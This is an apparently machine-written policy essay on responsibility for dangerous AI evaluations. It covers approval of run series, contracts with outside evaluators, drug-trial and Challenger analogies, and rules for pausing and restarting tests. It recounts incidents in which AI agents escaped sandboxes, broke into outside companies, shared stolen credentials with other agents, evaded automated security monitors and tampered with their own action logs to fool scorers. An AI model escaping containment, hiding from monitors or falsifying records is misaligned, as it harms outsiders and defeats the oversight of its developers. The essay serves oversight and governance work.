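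In its September 2026 proposal on training runs, OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", since nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines recommend using versions of the model from the training run to attack the test environment and every service the model could access. They also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. OpenAI wrote the guidelines for training, but someone approving an evaluation could ask for both measures.

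IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's proposed safety principles for frontier AI training, says that several senior leaders would review each case and any of them could veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This gives the people who want the run a personal reason to ensure it is well contained.

The main weakness of a safety case is that its writers usually want to conclude that the test is safe. *Towards safety cases* asks people to argue that something is safe, and a contributor to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* worries that this task encourages motivated reasoning over objective assessment. The researcher Joshua Clymer replies in the same discussion that most of the value lies in clearer thinking. Both can be right, and the Nimrod safety case shows how badly motivated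 reasoning can turn out. OpenAI's proposal calls for a partial remedy, written dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why. The approver should read the dissent before the argument for safety, and ask for one if there is none.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the proposal far better than current practice but still inadequate for sufficiently advanced systems. He would give the board and technical staff vetoes too, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He also wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even when the controls stop it. This second change would help approvers, because failed attempts are the best available warning about the next test.

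### Ten thousand runs and one fault

Approvers also need to know how a small risk grows over a long series. Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If each of 10,000 similar runs independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one break-in would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 35%.

The assumption of independence is wrong, though, because four of the six runs belonged to one evaluation and were dangerous for the same reason. Counting those four as a single event gives three events in 141,006 runs, and the chance of at least one event in 10,000 runs falls to about 19%.

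An invented example shows the effect of a shared fault. Suppose that one test network in 235 has an open route, and that one run in 100 on an open network breaks into a real company. The average risk per run is again one in 23,500. The table compares 10,000 runs, each on a separately built network, with 10,000 runs all on the same network.

| | Separate networks | One shared network |
|---|---|---|
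| Chance of at least one break-in | 35% | 0.4% |
| Average number of break-ins across all such series | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Average number when there is at least one | 1.2 | 100 |

Sharing a network makes an accident much less likely but much larger. It also makes checking far more worthwhile, since one inspection can protect all 10,000 runs. The example leaves out that agents can help one another. On 10 July one of OpenAI's agents posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the message board, where agents in other runs could find them. A success like that raises the risk in every later run.

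An approval should therefore cover the whole series. Under the American risk table the freight developer adopted, and at its estimate of $2 million per break-in, a single run with a risk of one in 23,500 is a medium risk, which the testing manager may accept. A batch of 100 independent runs has a risk of about 0.4%, which is serious and goes to the head of research. The full 10,000 runs are a high risk and need the chief executive's approval. With one shared network the risk is also high, because a hundred break-ins would cost $200 million. A team could keep the decision from the chief executive by requesting the runs in small batches, without giving a false figure. Requests from different teams should count as one series if their tests share a network, a login or a package server.

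### When refusing a test does harm

An approver who refuses a test may also be responsible for what follows. Many safety policies depend on what tests find. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which the developer delays a model that has a certain dangerous ability unless certain protections are in place. OpenAI's 2025 framework works this way. If nobody tests for the ability, the model may have it without anyone knowing, and may go on sale with too little protection.

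Testing sometimes changes what a company releases. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Incomplete testing also has consequences. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after seeing failures during limited internal use that its existing tests had not caught.

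This argument is weaker for a model that will never reach the public, such as the research model in the Hugging Face intrusion. There may still be a good reason to test such a model, since staff may use it for their own work and OpenAI's Critical threshold also applies to it. But the request should give that reason, because "we need to know before release" would not be true.

How much an approver is to blame for refusing a test depends on what she does next. Suppose the vice-president turns down the freight test and tells whoever decides on the release that nobody has measured the model's hacking ability. If that person then releases the model anyway, with weak safeguards, he or she bears most of the blame for the result. If the vice-president tells nobody, and has reason to think the release will go ahead, she bears a good part of the blame.

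People disagree about how much risk to outsiders a developer may accept for what it learns. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI's training runs should go ahead only with a guarantee that they will not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. If that guarantee is hard to give, he thinks that is the developer's problem. Thezvi would accept some expected damage if the developer could easily afford to pay for it and did pay, but not if the damage might be catastrophic. Heelan's rule, applied strictly to evaluations, could prevent tests that protect many more people than they endanger. Thezvi's is more workable, but money does not restore the privacy of a freight firm's customers, and nobody asked them whether they would accept the exchange.

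The vice-president had an easier choice. She could have refused to let the test start until someone had tried every connection, and the developer would have had its measurement a few days later.

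## Hiring an outside evaluator

In the freight case, the test network belonged to the contractor, so the vice-president couldn't simply send one of her own engineers to try the connections. The two companies should have agreed beforehand on who would check them.

A developer can hand an outside evaluator work that depends on knowing the evaluator's own machines, such as building the test network, checking that it is closed, watching its traffic and halting a run. The developer still chooses the evaluator and judges whether the test is worth its risk. Handing over that judgement makes less sense, because the developer has a better idea of how capable the model is, which safeguards it lacks and what will follow from the result.

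A developer that hands over a task also keeps a smaller duty to find out whether the evaluator is doing it. A vice-president who hires a competent contractor to check the network, and reads the result before she approves the test, has done most of what she should. If she never asks for the result, the check may still go undone, now at the contractor instead of at her own company.

### What Anthropic accepted

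Anthropic approached the fixes after its incidents with Irregular "as if the responsibility were ours alone", accepting that it could not wait for its partner to make outside tests safe. It also promised to check its vendors more rigorously and to connect its tests to their systems more securely. A company that has promised to check its vendors cannot easily claim, after another accident, that containment was the vendor's responsibility.

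Anthropic used the words "as if" to describe its attitude toward fixing the problems. It did not concede that it alone caused the incidents or that it owes anyone money, and it did not clear Irregular of blame.

The attitude is a good working rule, because if each company assumes that the other may have forgotten a check, the worst result is usually that they do the check twice. It is a poor rule for judging people afterwards, because if both companies accept the whole responsibility, outsiders still can't tell who failed to do what. It can also backfire if only the commissioner adopts it, because a contractor that expects its client to check everything may check less.

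### The rule in drug trials

Drug companies have long hired contractors, known as "contract research organisations", to run tests that may hurt people, and regulators have had to decide which company is responsible for what. The drug company, known as the sponsor, corresponds to whoever commissions a dangerous evaluation.

In the United States, section 312.52 of the federal rules on testing new drugs in people (eCFR, *Investigational New Drug Application*) lets a sponsor transfer any or all of its obligations to a contractor, but only in writing. The document must describe each transferred obligation, unless the sponsor transfers all of them, in which case a general statement is enough. The sponsor keeps any obligation the document leaves out, and the contractor must follow the regulations that apply to those it takes on. The sponsor's application to the US drug regulator, the FDA, must also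 list the transferred obligations and name the people responsible for monitoring the study and reviewing safety information.

In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011), FDA official Ann Meeker O'Connell traced sponsors' problems to "a lack of clarity in the transfer of obligations". Sponsors can also run into trouble by providing too little oversight during the trial.

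The American rule lets a sponsor transfer everything with a single sentence. The newer international guideline, ICH E6(R3), is stricter because the sponsor keeps oversight of work it has handed over. Its main parts took effect in the European Union in July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). *Study Oversight Implications of ICH GCP E6(R3)* (2024), by Veeva, which sells trial-management software, takes the draft to mean that sponsors must prove continuous oversight throughout a trial, not only at its end. *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026), from ACRP, an association of clinical researchers, adds that sponsors will have to keep thorough records of their decisions and reasons, especially when they outsource tasks.

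Neither rule applies to AI tests, but each would have changed the argument about the live internet connection, which Anthropic explained as a misunderstanding between the two companies. Under the American rule, what each company believed would have mattered much less than what they had written down. Anthropic would have been responsible for closing the network unless a document gave that duty to Irregular. Under the international guideline, Anthropic would have had to show in either case that it was overseeing the work. That would have been difficult, since by Anthropic's own account neither company had properly checked the routes to the internet.

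The default is just as easy to apply to the freight case. The contract didn't assign the check to anyone, so it remained the developer's responsibility. The default doesn't ensure that the network gets checked, only that it's clear afterwards who should have checked it. But a developer that knows it will be responsible for whatever the contract leaves unassigned has a good reason to assign each task explicitly.

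### One death in Rennes

A drug trial in Rennes, France, shows how responsibility can be divided when the paperwork is incomplete. In January 2016 the French contractor Biotrial was running the first human trial of BIA 10-2474, a new compound from the Portuguese company Bial. One volunteer died and five others went to hospital.

*Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel 2016), a report for the French social affairs inspectorate, states that the first volunteer entered hospital on Sunday 10 January. Biotrial's staff recognised a possible link to the drug. The next morning, more than ten hours later, they gave the other volunteers in his group their sixth dose without first asking the hospital how he was. His condition had worsened in the early morning, and they would have learned this if they had telephoned.

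The inspectors found three major failings. Biotrial did not ask about the sick man's condition and so did not suspend the dosing. It did not tell the other volunteers what had happened or ask whether they still consented. The health authority learned of the event only on Thursday 14 January, and the inspectors held both companies responsible for the delay. They also criticised Bial for choosing a dose of 50 milligrams with too little caution. The previous group had received 20 milligrams, and the data on how their bodies absorbed and cleared the drug were not yet available.

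The inspectors did not think the authorities had been wrong to permit the trial. The written plan broke no rule, but it left the two companies a lot of latitude. It set a threshold for halting dose increases from one group to the next, but no conditions for halting the trial within a group. The division of reporting duties between Bial and Biotrial was also vague, which made a quick report to the authorities less likely. On Monday morning, therefore, Biotrial's staff had a warning but no rule requiring them to stop. The inspectors still blamed them, because the duty to protect the volunteers did not depend on the plan.

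Biotrial's head told Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, that Bial decides when to move to human testing, and that the drug agency and the ethics committees authorise it. That fairly answers anyone who blames Biotrial for starting the trial, but the inspectors' main charge concerned the dose on the second day. An approval given before a warning cannot excuse what the operator does after the warning. For the same reason, Biotrial's conduct on Monday does not excuse Bial's choice of dose.

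Vetting the contractor had not been enough either. Biotrial held a valid licence for the site and had passed two inspections in 2014.

The criminal case began on 14 June 2016, when Paris prosecutors opened a judicial investigation for involuntary manslaughter and involuntary injury against persons unknown. It named neither company, although the health ministry had already found both at fault "on several counts", according to Reuters' *French Prosecutors Open Probe into Fatal Drug Trial* (2016). The judges had to decide whether criminal faults had certainly contributed to the harm or whether it was a scientific accident. The cause of death was also open to argument. The drug agency's experts concluded that the compound was toxic, but Le Quotidien du Médecin reported the prosecutor as saying that the dead man had a hidden vascular condition that might explain his death. Nobody had been charged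 at the time of the June 2016 coverage, so it does not establish guilt.

### What the contract should settle

A contract for a dangerous evaluation should specify what the companies in Rennes left vague. The table shows one workable way to divide responsibility for the freight test.

| Matter | Outside evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Tries every route out of the network and dates the result | Has someone else repeat the attempt |
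| Logs | Watches network traffic during the runs | Watches the model's reasoning and actions |
| Stopping | May halt at any time and still gets paid | May halt at any time, giving a written reason |
| Victims | Telephones the developer as soon as it suspects a break-in | Warns the victim within a day; otherwise the evaluator may |
| Payment | Pays for losses that its own carelessness caused | Pays the rest, including what the evaluator cannot afford |
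| Faults found later | Tells every client whose runs the fault affected | Tells the evaluator at once about any fault it finds |

The row on logs splits the work between the two companies because each sees things the other may miss. Anthropic found its incidents by reading transcripts, where some models recognised that their targets were real. An evaluator that watches only its network would see a connection to an unknown address, but might not learn what the model thought it was doing. Anthropic resumed outside hacking tests in August 2026 with real-time monitoring and stricter requirements for its partners, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026).

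Ordinary contracts cover these matters badly because companies wrote them for other kinds of work. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) contains its standard terms for contractors. Anthropic's contract with Irregular may well have been different, but these terms show what a developer gets if it uses a general form for a hazardous test.

Under those terms, a contractor must report a security incident to Anthropic within 48 hours, and may do so by e-mail. The engineer in the freight case would have complied, even though nobody read the e-mail until Monday. The clause is also part of an attachment about protecting personal data and Anthropic's own information, so it probably would not apply to a break-in at an unrelated company.

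Confidentiality is another obstacle to warning victims. The contractor's results are Anthropic's confidential information, and the contractor may normally share them only with people who need them for the work. A contractor that found a stranger's customer records in its logs might reasonably wonder whether it could call the owner. A sentence in the contract permitting the call would remove the doubt. The payment terms can also discourage a contractor from halting an evaluation, because Anthropic pays only for work it accepts. An engineer who stops two hundred runs on a suspicion needs to know that his employer will still get its fee.

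The standard terms make the contractor cover claims by outsiders to the extent that they arise from its negligence, but not to the extent that they arise from following Anthropic's written instructions. Suppose the freight developer had used these terms, the firm's loss was $2 million, and the two companies agreed that the contractor's careless wiring accounted for 60% of it. The contractor would owe $1.2 million. The developer would bear the other $800,000, because it had ordered in writing an attack by an unguarded model over a weekend. The agreement caps most liability at the value of the contract, but it does not cap liability for these claims.

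The contractor may not have $1.2 million. The agreement requires at least $1 million of general liability insurance and another $1 million on top, but the policies it describes cover injuries, property damage and similar claims. It doesn't list cover for stolen data, though the parties can add it. If the contractor goes bankrupt, its promise is worthless, and the freight firm cannot enforce the agreement because it gives outsiders no rights. The developer should therefore pay any part of the contractor's share that the contractor can't, because it wanted the test, stood to gain from it, and chose a contractor that might be unable to pay. An arrangement between the two companies also doesn't remove any claim the victim has against either of them.

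### Learning later that a test was unsafe

A client can do everything in the table and still discover months later that its tests ran on a faulty network. A commentary in SC Media, a publication for security professionals, proposes contract terms for that case. The evaluator would keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, the actual network access, the list of permitted targets, and the model and safeguards used. It would tell a client about any serious defect in an environment the client's runs had used, even if the defect was found in someone else's test. The client could also ask the evaluator to trace which of its past runs the defect had affected.

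The case for such terms is stronger because Irregular's problems affected more than one client. SC Media reports that OpenAI disclosed a separate evaluation with Irregular in which a supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet and the model attacked a real site that shared a fictional target's name. Irregular later said that its clients' disclosures stemmed from the same issue in one evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three different fictional scenarios, unless the two companies mean different things by "scenario". Good run records would show whether the accounts conflict.

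An evaluator has to keep such records long enough for a later investigation to use them. Anthropic's standard terms require contractors to keep logs of access to protected information for at least 90 days. If an evaluator applied the same period to its test logs, by 23 July, when Anthropic began its search, it could have deleted everything from before 24 April, possibly including logs of Anthropic's earliest incidents, which date from that month.

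SC Media would limit the evaluator's duty to report to serious defects in systems that the client actually used, and would leave out other clients' confidential information. This answers evaluators who may object that they would have to reveal one client's business to another or report every trivial bug. The client should have the same duty to the evaluator. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and told Irregular the following Monday. If another client had been using the same environment that weekend, Irregular could not have warned it about what Anthropic had found.

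### Control of the test and control of the findings

Almost everything in the table gives the developer more control over the evaluator's work, but developers hire outsiders partly to get an independent judgement. A developer that watches every run sees the results before the evaluator has interpreted them, and one that can halt tests can stop a test because its results would be embarrassing. Safety limits that leave the evaluator with fewer tools or runs may also lead it to conclude that a model is weaker than it is, and the developer may be happy with that conclusion.

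Outside evaluators start from a weak position. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The two companies also choose their reviewers. Anthropic's standard terms would bar a contractor from making any public statement about the agreement without permission.

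The developers' worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with an unguarded model and poor security could cause the harm that the test is meant to help prevent.

The sensible compromise is to let the developer control containment and the evaluator control the findings. The developer may insist on a closed network, monitor the traffic and stop the runs. The evaluator chooses the tasks, scores the answers and draws the conclusions. If the developer halts or limits a test, it gives a reason in writing, and the evaluator may make the halt or limit public. Some abuse would still be possible, since it is easy to find a plausible safety reason to stop a hacking test. But if a developer stopped only the tests that were going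 badly, others could see the pattern. The people watching for escapes should also be separate from those who train or sell the model, because otherwise the test's tasks may end up in the next model's training.

Changing who chooses the evaluator would address more of the problem. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend accrediting evaluators and brokering their relationships with AI companies, and they list government-led development as one option. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. If the law set a minimum, an evaluator could refuse a four-day test without losing the work to a less careful competitor.

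### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives one evaluator, METR, much more access and a right to publish. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require them to black out information in narrow categories fixed in advance, but they may say publicly whether they think Anthropic was right to require it.

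Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks an evaluator of the most advanced models needs expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish.

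This is also a large change for METR. It once denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described that early work as informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements. By early 2026 it was assessing the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report.

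It is fair to ask whether six people who work in Anthropic's offices can stay independent. METR has acknowledged that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that provide them. But it takes no other payment from AI companies and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably manage without Anthropic's goodwill. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, less clearly meets the condition of independence, because it also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other firms.

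Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Regulators send bank examiners, whereas METR is there by agreement with the company it examines. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that they will have as much to read as employees do and will spend most of their time keeping up. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people could find out who approved a particular test, which Anthropic's own review of its incidents left out. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be the quickest way to ask.

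People with this much access may also learn of a dangerous test before it starts. The rights Anthropic announced cover access and publication, but not stopping a test. If one of the six saw a plan for two hundred weekend runs on a network that nobody had checked, and mentioned it only in a report months later, that person would deserve some of the blame for a resulting break-in. Giving the team the power to approve tests would be the wrong remedy, because the team would then have to judge its own decisions when it investigated an accident. Anthropic would do better to name a senior person whom the team can warn before a test, and to let the team publish the warning and the answer.

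## Supervising a test and stopping it

An approver has to rely on what people believe before a test starts. Once the test is running, a supervisor may learn that some of those beliefs were wrong, and she has to act without waiting for the approver to reconsider.

### What a supervisor owes during a run

A supervisor must be reachable for as long as the test runs, including nights and weekends, or name a deputy who is. In the freight case, nobody at the developer was on duty, so the engineer's e-mail went unread until Monday. A staffed telephone line would have been enough to avoid that delay.

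The supervisor must also make sure that warnings reach her. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. A supervisor in that position should ask for fewer tests or more staff, so that someone has time to read the warnings.

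To understand a warning, the person supervising a test doesn't have to follow every technical step, but she should know what the agents could do next if the worst explanation were true, and whether anyone has seen similar behaviour before. The leaders handling OpenAI's alert of 5 July failed on the second point because they didn't know about the message board that responders had found eight days earlier. Having every new shift read a log of past warnings would make this less likely.

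If a supervisor receives a warning and the facts are unclear, she should halt the test if she has the authority, since her staff can repeat a test but cannot undo a break-in. If she lacks the authority, she should pass the warning to someone who has it, and keep calling until that person answers. She should also protect staff who halt a test over a false alarm, because an engineer who gets in trouble for one halt will wait longer before the next.

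### OpenAI's rules for pausing a test

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring software detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment themselves. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

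The most useful change is that the new rule requires staff to have a special reason to continue a test. On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that stopping was not required, as if they needed a special reason to stop.

The company is also working on tools that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page, and on a way to halt every test of a given type at once. It has promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may pause or end a test, isolate systems, arrange warnings to outsiders, and approve a return to normal. Its August documents do not name the holders of these powers.

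On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. If the alert had counted as severe, the new time limits would have required a pause by 13:03. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets after that deadline, at 14:43, and took control of one of the company's host computers at 15:59.

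### The warning of 27 June under these rules

OpenAI has not published the time of the alert on 27 June, so suppose that it came at 10:00.

| Latest time | What should happen | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | Staff learn that agents are scanning the internal network | Security and research staff, paged if the alert is severe |
| 11:00 | The run pauses, unless staff have shown that the alert is false | The staff who were paged |
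| After the pause | Someone approves a restart or ends the test | Not public |

The responders that day had traced the activity to the agents, so they knew the alert was genuine. If the alert was severe, the new rules would have required them to pause the run, and advising that it could continue would have been a violation.

A pause that Saturday would have come before 29 June, when agents first used their administrator access to run their own code on the server. Investigators might also have found the administrator accounts that agents had created the evening before the alert. It is less certain that a pause would have protected Hugging Face, because the agents later escaped through a different flaw. But whoever decided whether to restart would have known about the message board.

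It isn't clear that the rules would have applied to the June alert. It came from a security tool, whereas OpenAI describes the 30-minute limits as part of the system that monitors a model's reasoning. The responders might also have rated the alert as less than severe, since they had not found that the agents had left OpenAI's network. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends defining in advance when unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, with scanning and attempts to bypass controls among the triggers. With such a definition, the response would not have depended on how severe the responders judged the alert to be.

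### Who may overrule a pause

Suppose the responders pause the run, and the head of research, who has a release date to meet, orders them to continue. The published rules do not settle whether they must obey. Under the best arrangement, anyone paged can pause a test, but only someone whose results do not depend on it can resume it. An executive who orders the runs to continue has accepted a risk, and should have to record that decision under her name.

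The people paged may also disagree. Safety, security and research staff are all supposed to respond, and when an alert comes at night, the others will give weight to reassurance from research staff, who know the test best. If security staff still have doubts, the run should pause, because nobody has established that the alert is false. OpenAI should put this rule in writing.

How much to pause is another open question. OpenAI's phrase is "the relevant activity", but many research jobs shared the package server in June, so pausing one run would have left the message board open to the others.

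OpenAI's wording is also weaker than some of the press coverage suggests. The company expects staff to pause, while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures call for them to pause immediately. A responder worried about wasting a weekend of expensive computing needs to be told to pause immediately.

Even a firm rule allows up to an hour between detection and pause. On 11 July, agents uploaded a booby-trapped file to Hugging Face and received internal data three minutes later. They then took almost 13 hours to gain administrator access across several groups of servers, according to Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted by IANS. A pause after an hour would not have prevented the first theft, but it would have come early enough to prevent most of what followed.

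A strict rule will produce unnecessary pauses, and staff who tire of them may start rating alerts as less severe than they are. Someone outside the testing team should therefore review a sample of the alerts that staff downgraded.

### Restarting as a new approval

A supervisor can resume a test after a power cut, because the outage doesn't change anything the approver believed about the test. After an escape, restarting requires new evidence and a new signature from someone at least as senior as the first approver, because the original approval assumed that the test was contained.

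The freight test shows why seniority matters. Before the accident, the research lead put the chance of an open route at 5%, which made a break-in during ten runs about 0.9% likely, a risk the head of research could accept. If the developer closes that route after the accident but now thinks there is a 20% chance of another open route, the same ten runs carry a risk of about 3.7%, which only the chief executive can accept.

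OpenAI had some evidence that the problem was over before its restart on 7 July, since it had repaired the weakness it knew about. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, which OpenAI says was only a side effect. Anyone who inspected the new server would have found no messages and could have taken this as a sign that the problem was over.

OpenAI's timeline gives another reason for doubt. It records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on 6 July, the day before the tests resumed. OpenAI does not identify who or what made them, but if agents did, they were still looking for a way out. Agents found one at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

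Whoever approved the restart should have asked for an explanation of how the agents escaped, a list of earlier warnings about the same server, and a new attempt to escape the repaired environment. The responders who handled the compromise should have had to agree to the restart or put their objections in writing. This might have taken a week or two, and the research model had no release deadline.

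OpenAI gathered much better evidence in the autumn. After an escape in September, it paused training of its most capable models and used the pause to have teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

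OpenAI said the exercise had found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet without being detected by its monitoring. There could still be a route that is difficult to use, or one that the monitors would notice. A supervisor could reasonably accept that risk, but only if someone were ready to respond when the monitors raised an alert.

The evidence also came largely from OpenAI itself. During a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Neither newspaper names the person who approved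 the restart.

Whoever approves resuming a test should also state what the approval covers. OpenAI had earlier paused internal use of its model for long tasks, then resumed it with new safeguards. On 20 July it reported no serious circumvention of them since. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that the company had certified these safeguards itself, and that they were switched off in the test it disclosed the next day. The second point matters more for a supervisor, because evidence that a model behaves well with safeguards on is not a reason to restart a test with them off.

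### The Challenger comparison

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals in its booster rockets, called O-rings, had failed in cold weather. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers had dealt with O-ring problems before, for example by adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Engineers warned about the cold before the launch, but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

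According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the official inquiry and the press explained the launch as wrongdoing by managers who knowingly overrode the engineers to keep to the schedule and budget. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this view in her 1996 book of the same name and concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake. She attributed it to "the normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gradually comes to accept departures from its own safety standards.

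AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a patient-safety website's summary of her book, lists two causes besides time pressure. Knowledge was scattered among groups that tended towards secrecy, and people played down or explained away test results they did not want.

Some of this fits OpenAI. An employee told Time, as quoted by The Decoder, that "models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them". In early July the company again found a flaw, repaired it and carried on, much as NASA had with the putty. The staff who let the run continue on 27 June may have grown used to agents misbehaving, but this is only a plausible guess because nobody has published their reasons.

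The comparison fits the leaders less well. NASA's managers knew about the O-rings and had come to accept the risk. OpenAI's incident-response leaders, by the company's account, did not know about the message board, so they could not have grown used to the warning. Scattered knowledge explains their part better than normalisation. The warnings also worsened quickly, from notes on a server in May to an administrator-level compromise by early July, whereas NASA's managers had grown comfortable over many successful flights.

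Some people at OpenAI may also have knowingly put the schedule first. Vaughan rejected that kind of explanation at NASA, but her findings there cannot rule it out at OpenAI. Frenkel and colleagues describe two employees' e-mails about monitoring, and the executives' reply to those employees is evidence for it. An executive who knowingly put the schedule first has a weaker excuse than a responder who had seen a dozen harmless alerts and assumed the next was harmless too.

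A supervisor can count escapes to avoid coming to see them as normal. After a second escape from the same environment, someone who did not help repair it after the first should decide whether the test continues.

### The defence that leaders did not know

OpenAI's incident-response leaders can say in their defence that they did not know about the message board. Ignorance morally excuses a supervisor only if she took reasonable steps to find out, however the criminal law treats it. She has a good defence if her staff hid a warning from her despite her questions, or if no competent person could have found the danger. The flaw that the agents exploited on 8 July was previously unknown, so nobody at OpenAI is to blame merely for not knowing about it.

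The message board was different, because people inside the company had already seen it. On 5 July a leader could have asked whether anyone had noticed agents misusing the package server before. The responders of 27 June and the team that had seen the board in May could both have answered. The leaders were dealing with a compromised server on a holiday weekend, and the board may have looked like a minor detail, so it is understandable that they didn't ask that Sunday. They had little excuse for not asking before the tests resumed on the Tuesday.

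If the May team had no reason to report and nobody kept a record, the fault lies mostly with whoever set up the reporting lines. Mowshowitz (2026) is harder on the team, writing in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that it decided not to pass the information upwards. OpenAI's account, however, leaves open whether the team told someone who then did nothing, in which case the blame would fall on different people.

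Leaders might also say that the agents concealed what they were doing. Mowshowitz replied in a July post, *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, that the model had not worked hard to hide from OpenAI and that the company "just didn't look". Later findings partly support him. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood found the agents evading automated security checks but making less effort to avoid humans. The agents did tamper with records of their own actions, as Forlini describes, but mainly to fool the software that scored their answers. A person reading the agents' messages during the runs would have had a good chance of noticing what they were doing.

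The hardest criticism to answer comes from Jake Williams, another of the experts quoted by IANS. He argues that the security team knew agents were exploiting the package server but did not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt, and he calls this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI did add restrictions. But the team had learned which server the agents were attacking, and restarting without watching that server more closely is hard to justify, even for someone who had never heard of the message board.

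Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, presumes that the choices behind the test reached Sam Altman, the chief executive. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Altman is not closely involved in security. If they are right, he may not have known about the restart, and the fair criticism of him would concern whom he put in charge and what he required them to report. Ignorance is less of an excuse for the executives who received the two employees' e-mails. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company has internal channels for reporting safety concerns, but in this case the warning did reach executives. They may not have known about the message board, but they had heard that nobody was watching the tests properly, and better monitoring could have revealed the board.

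## When the company that ordered the test is legally liable

An employer must usually pay for its employees' wrongs, so the freight firm would only have to prove that somebody on the developer's staff was careless. It would not have to find out which executive ignored a warning. The claim becomes harder to win if the careless person worked for a contractor, or if the victim lost only data. No court appears to have decided a case about an AI test that harmed an outsider, so lawyers have to argue from rules that judges developed for barges, reservoirs and chemical plants.

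### Duty and loss

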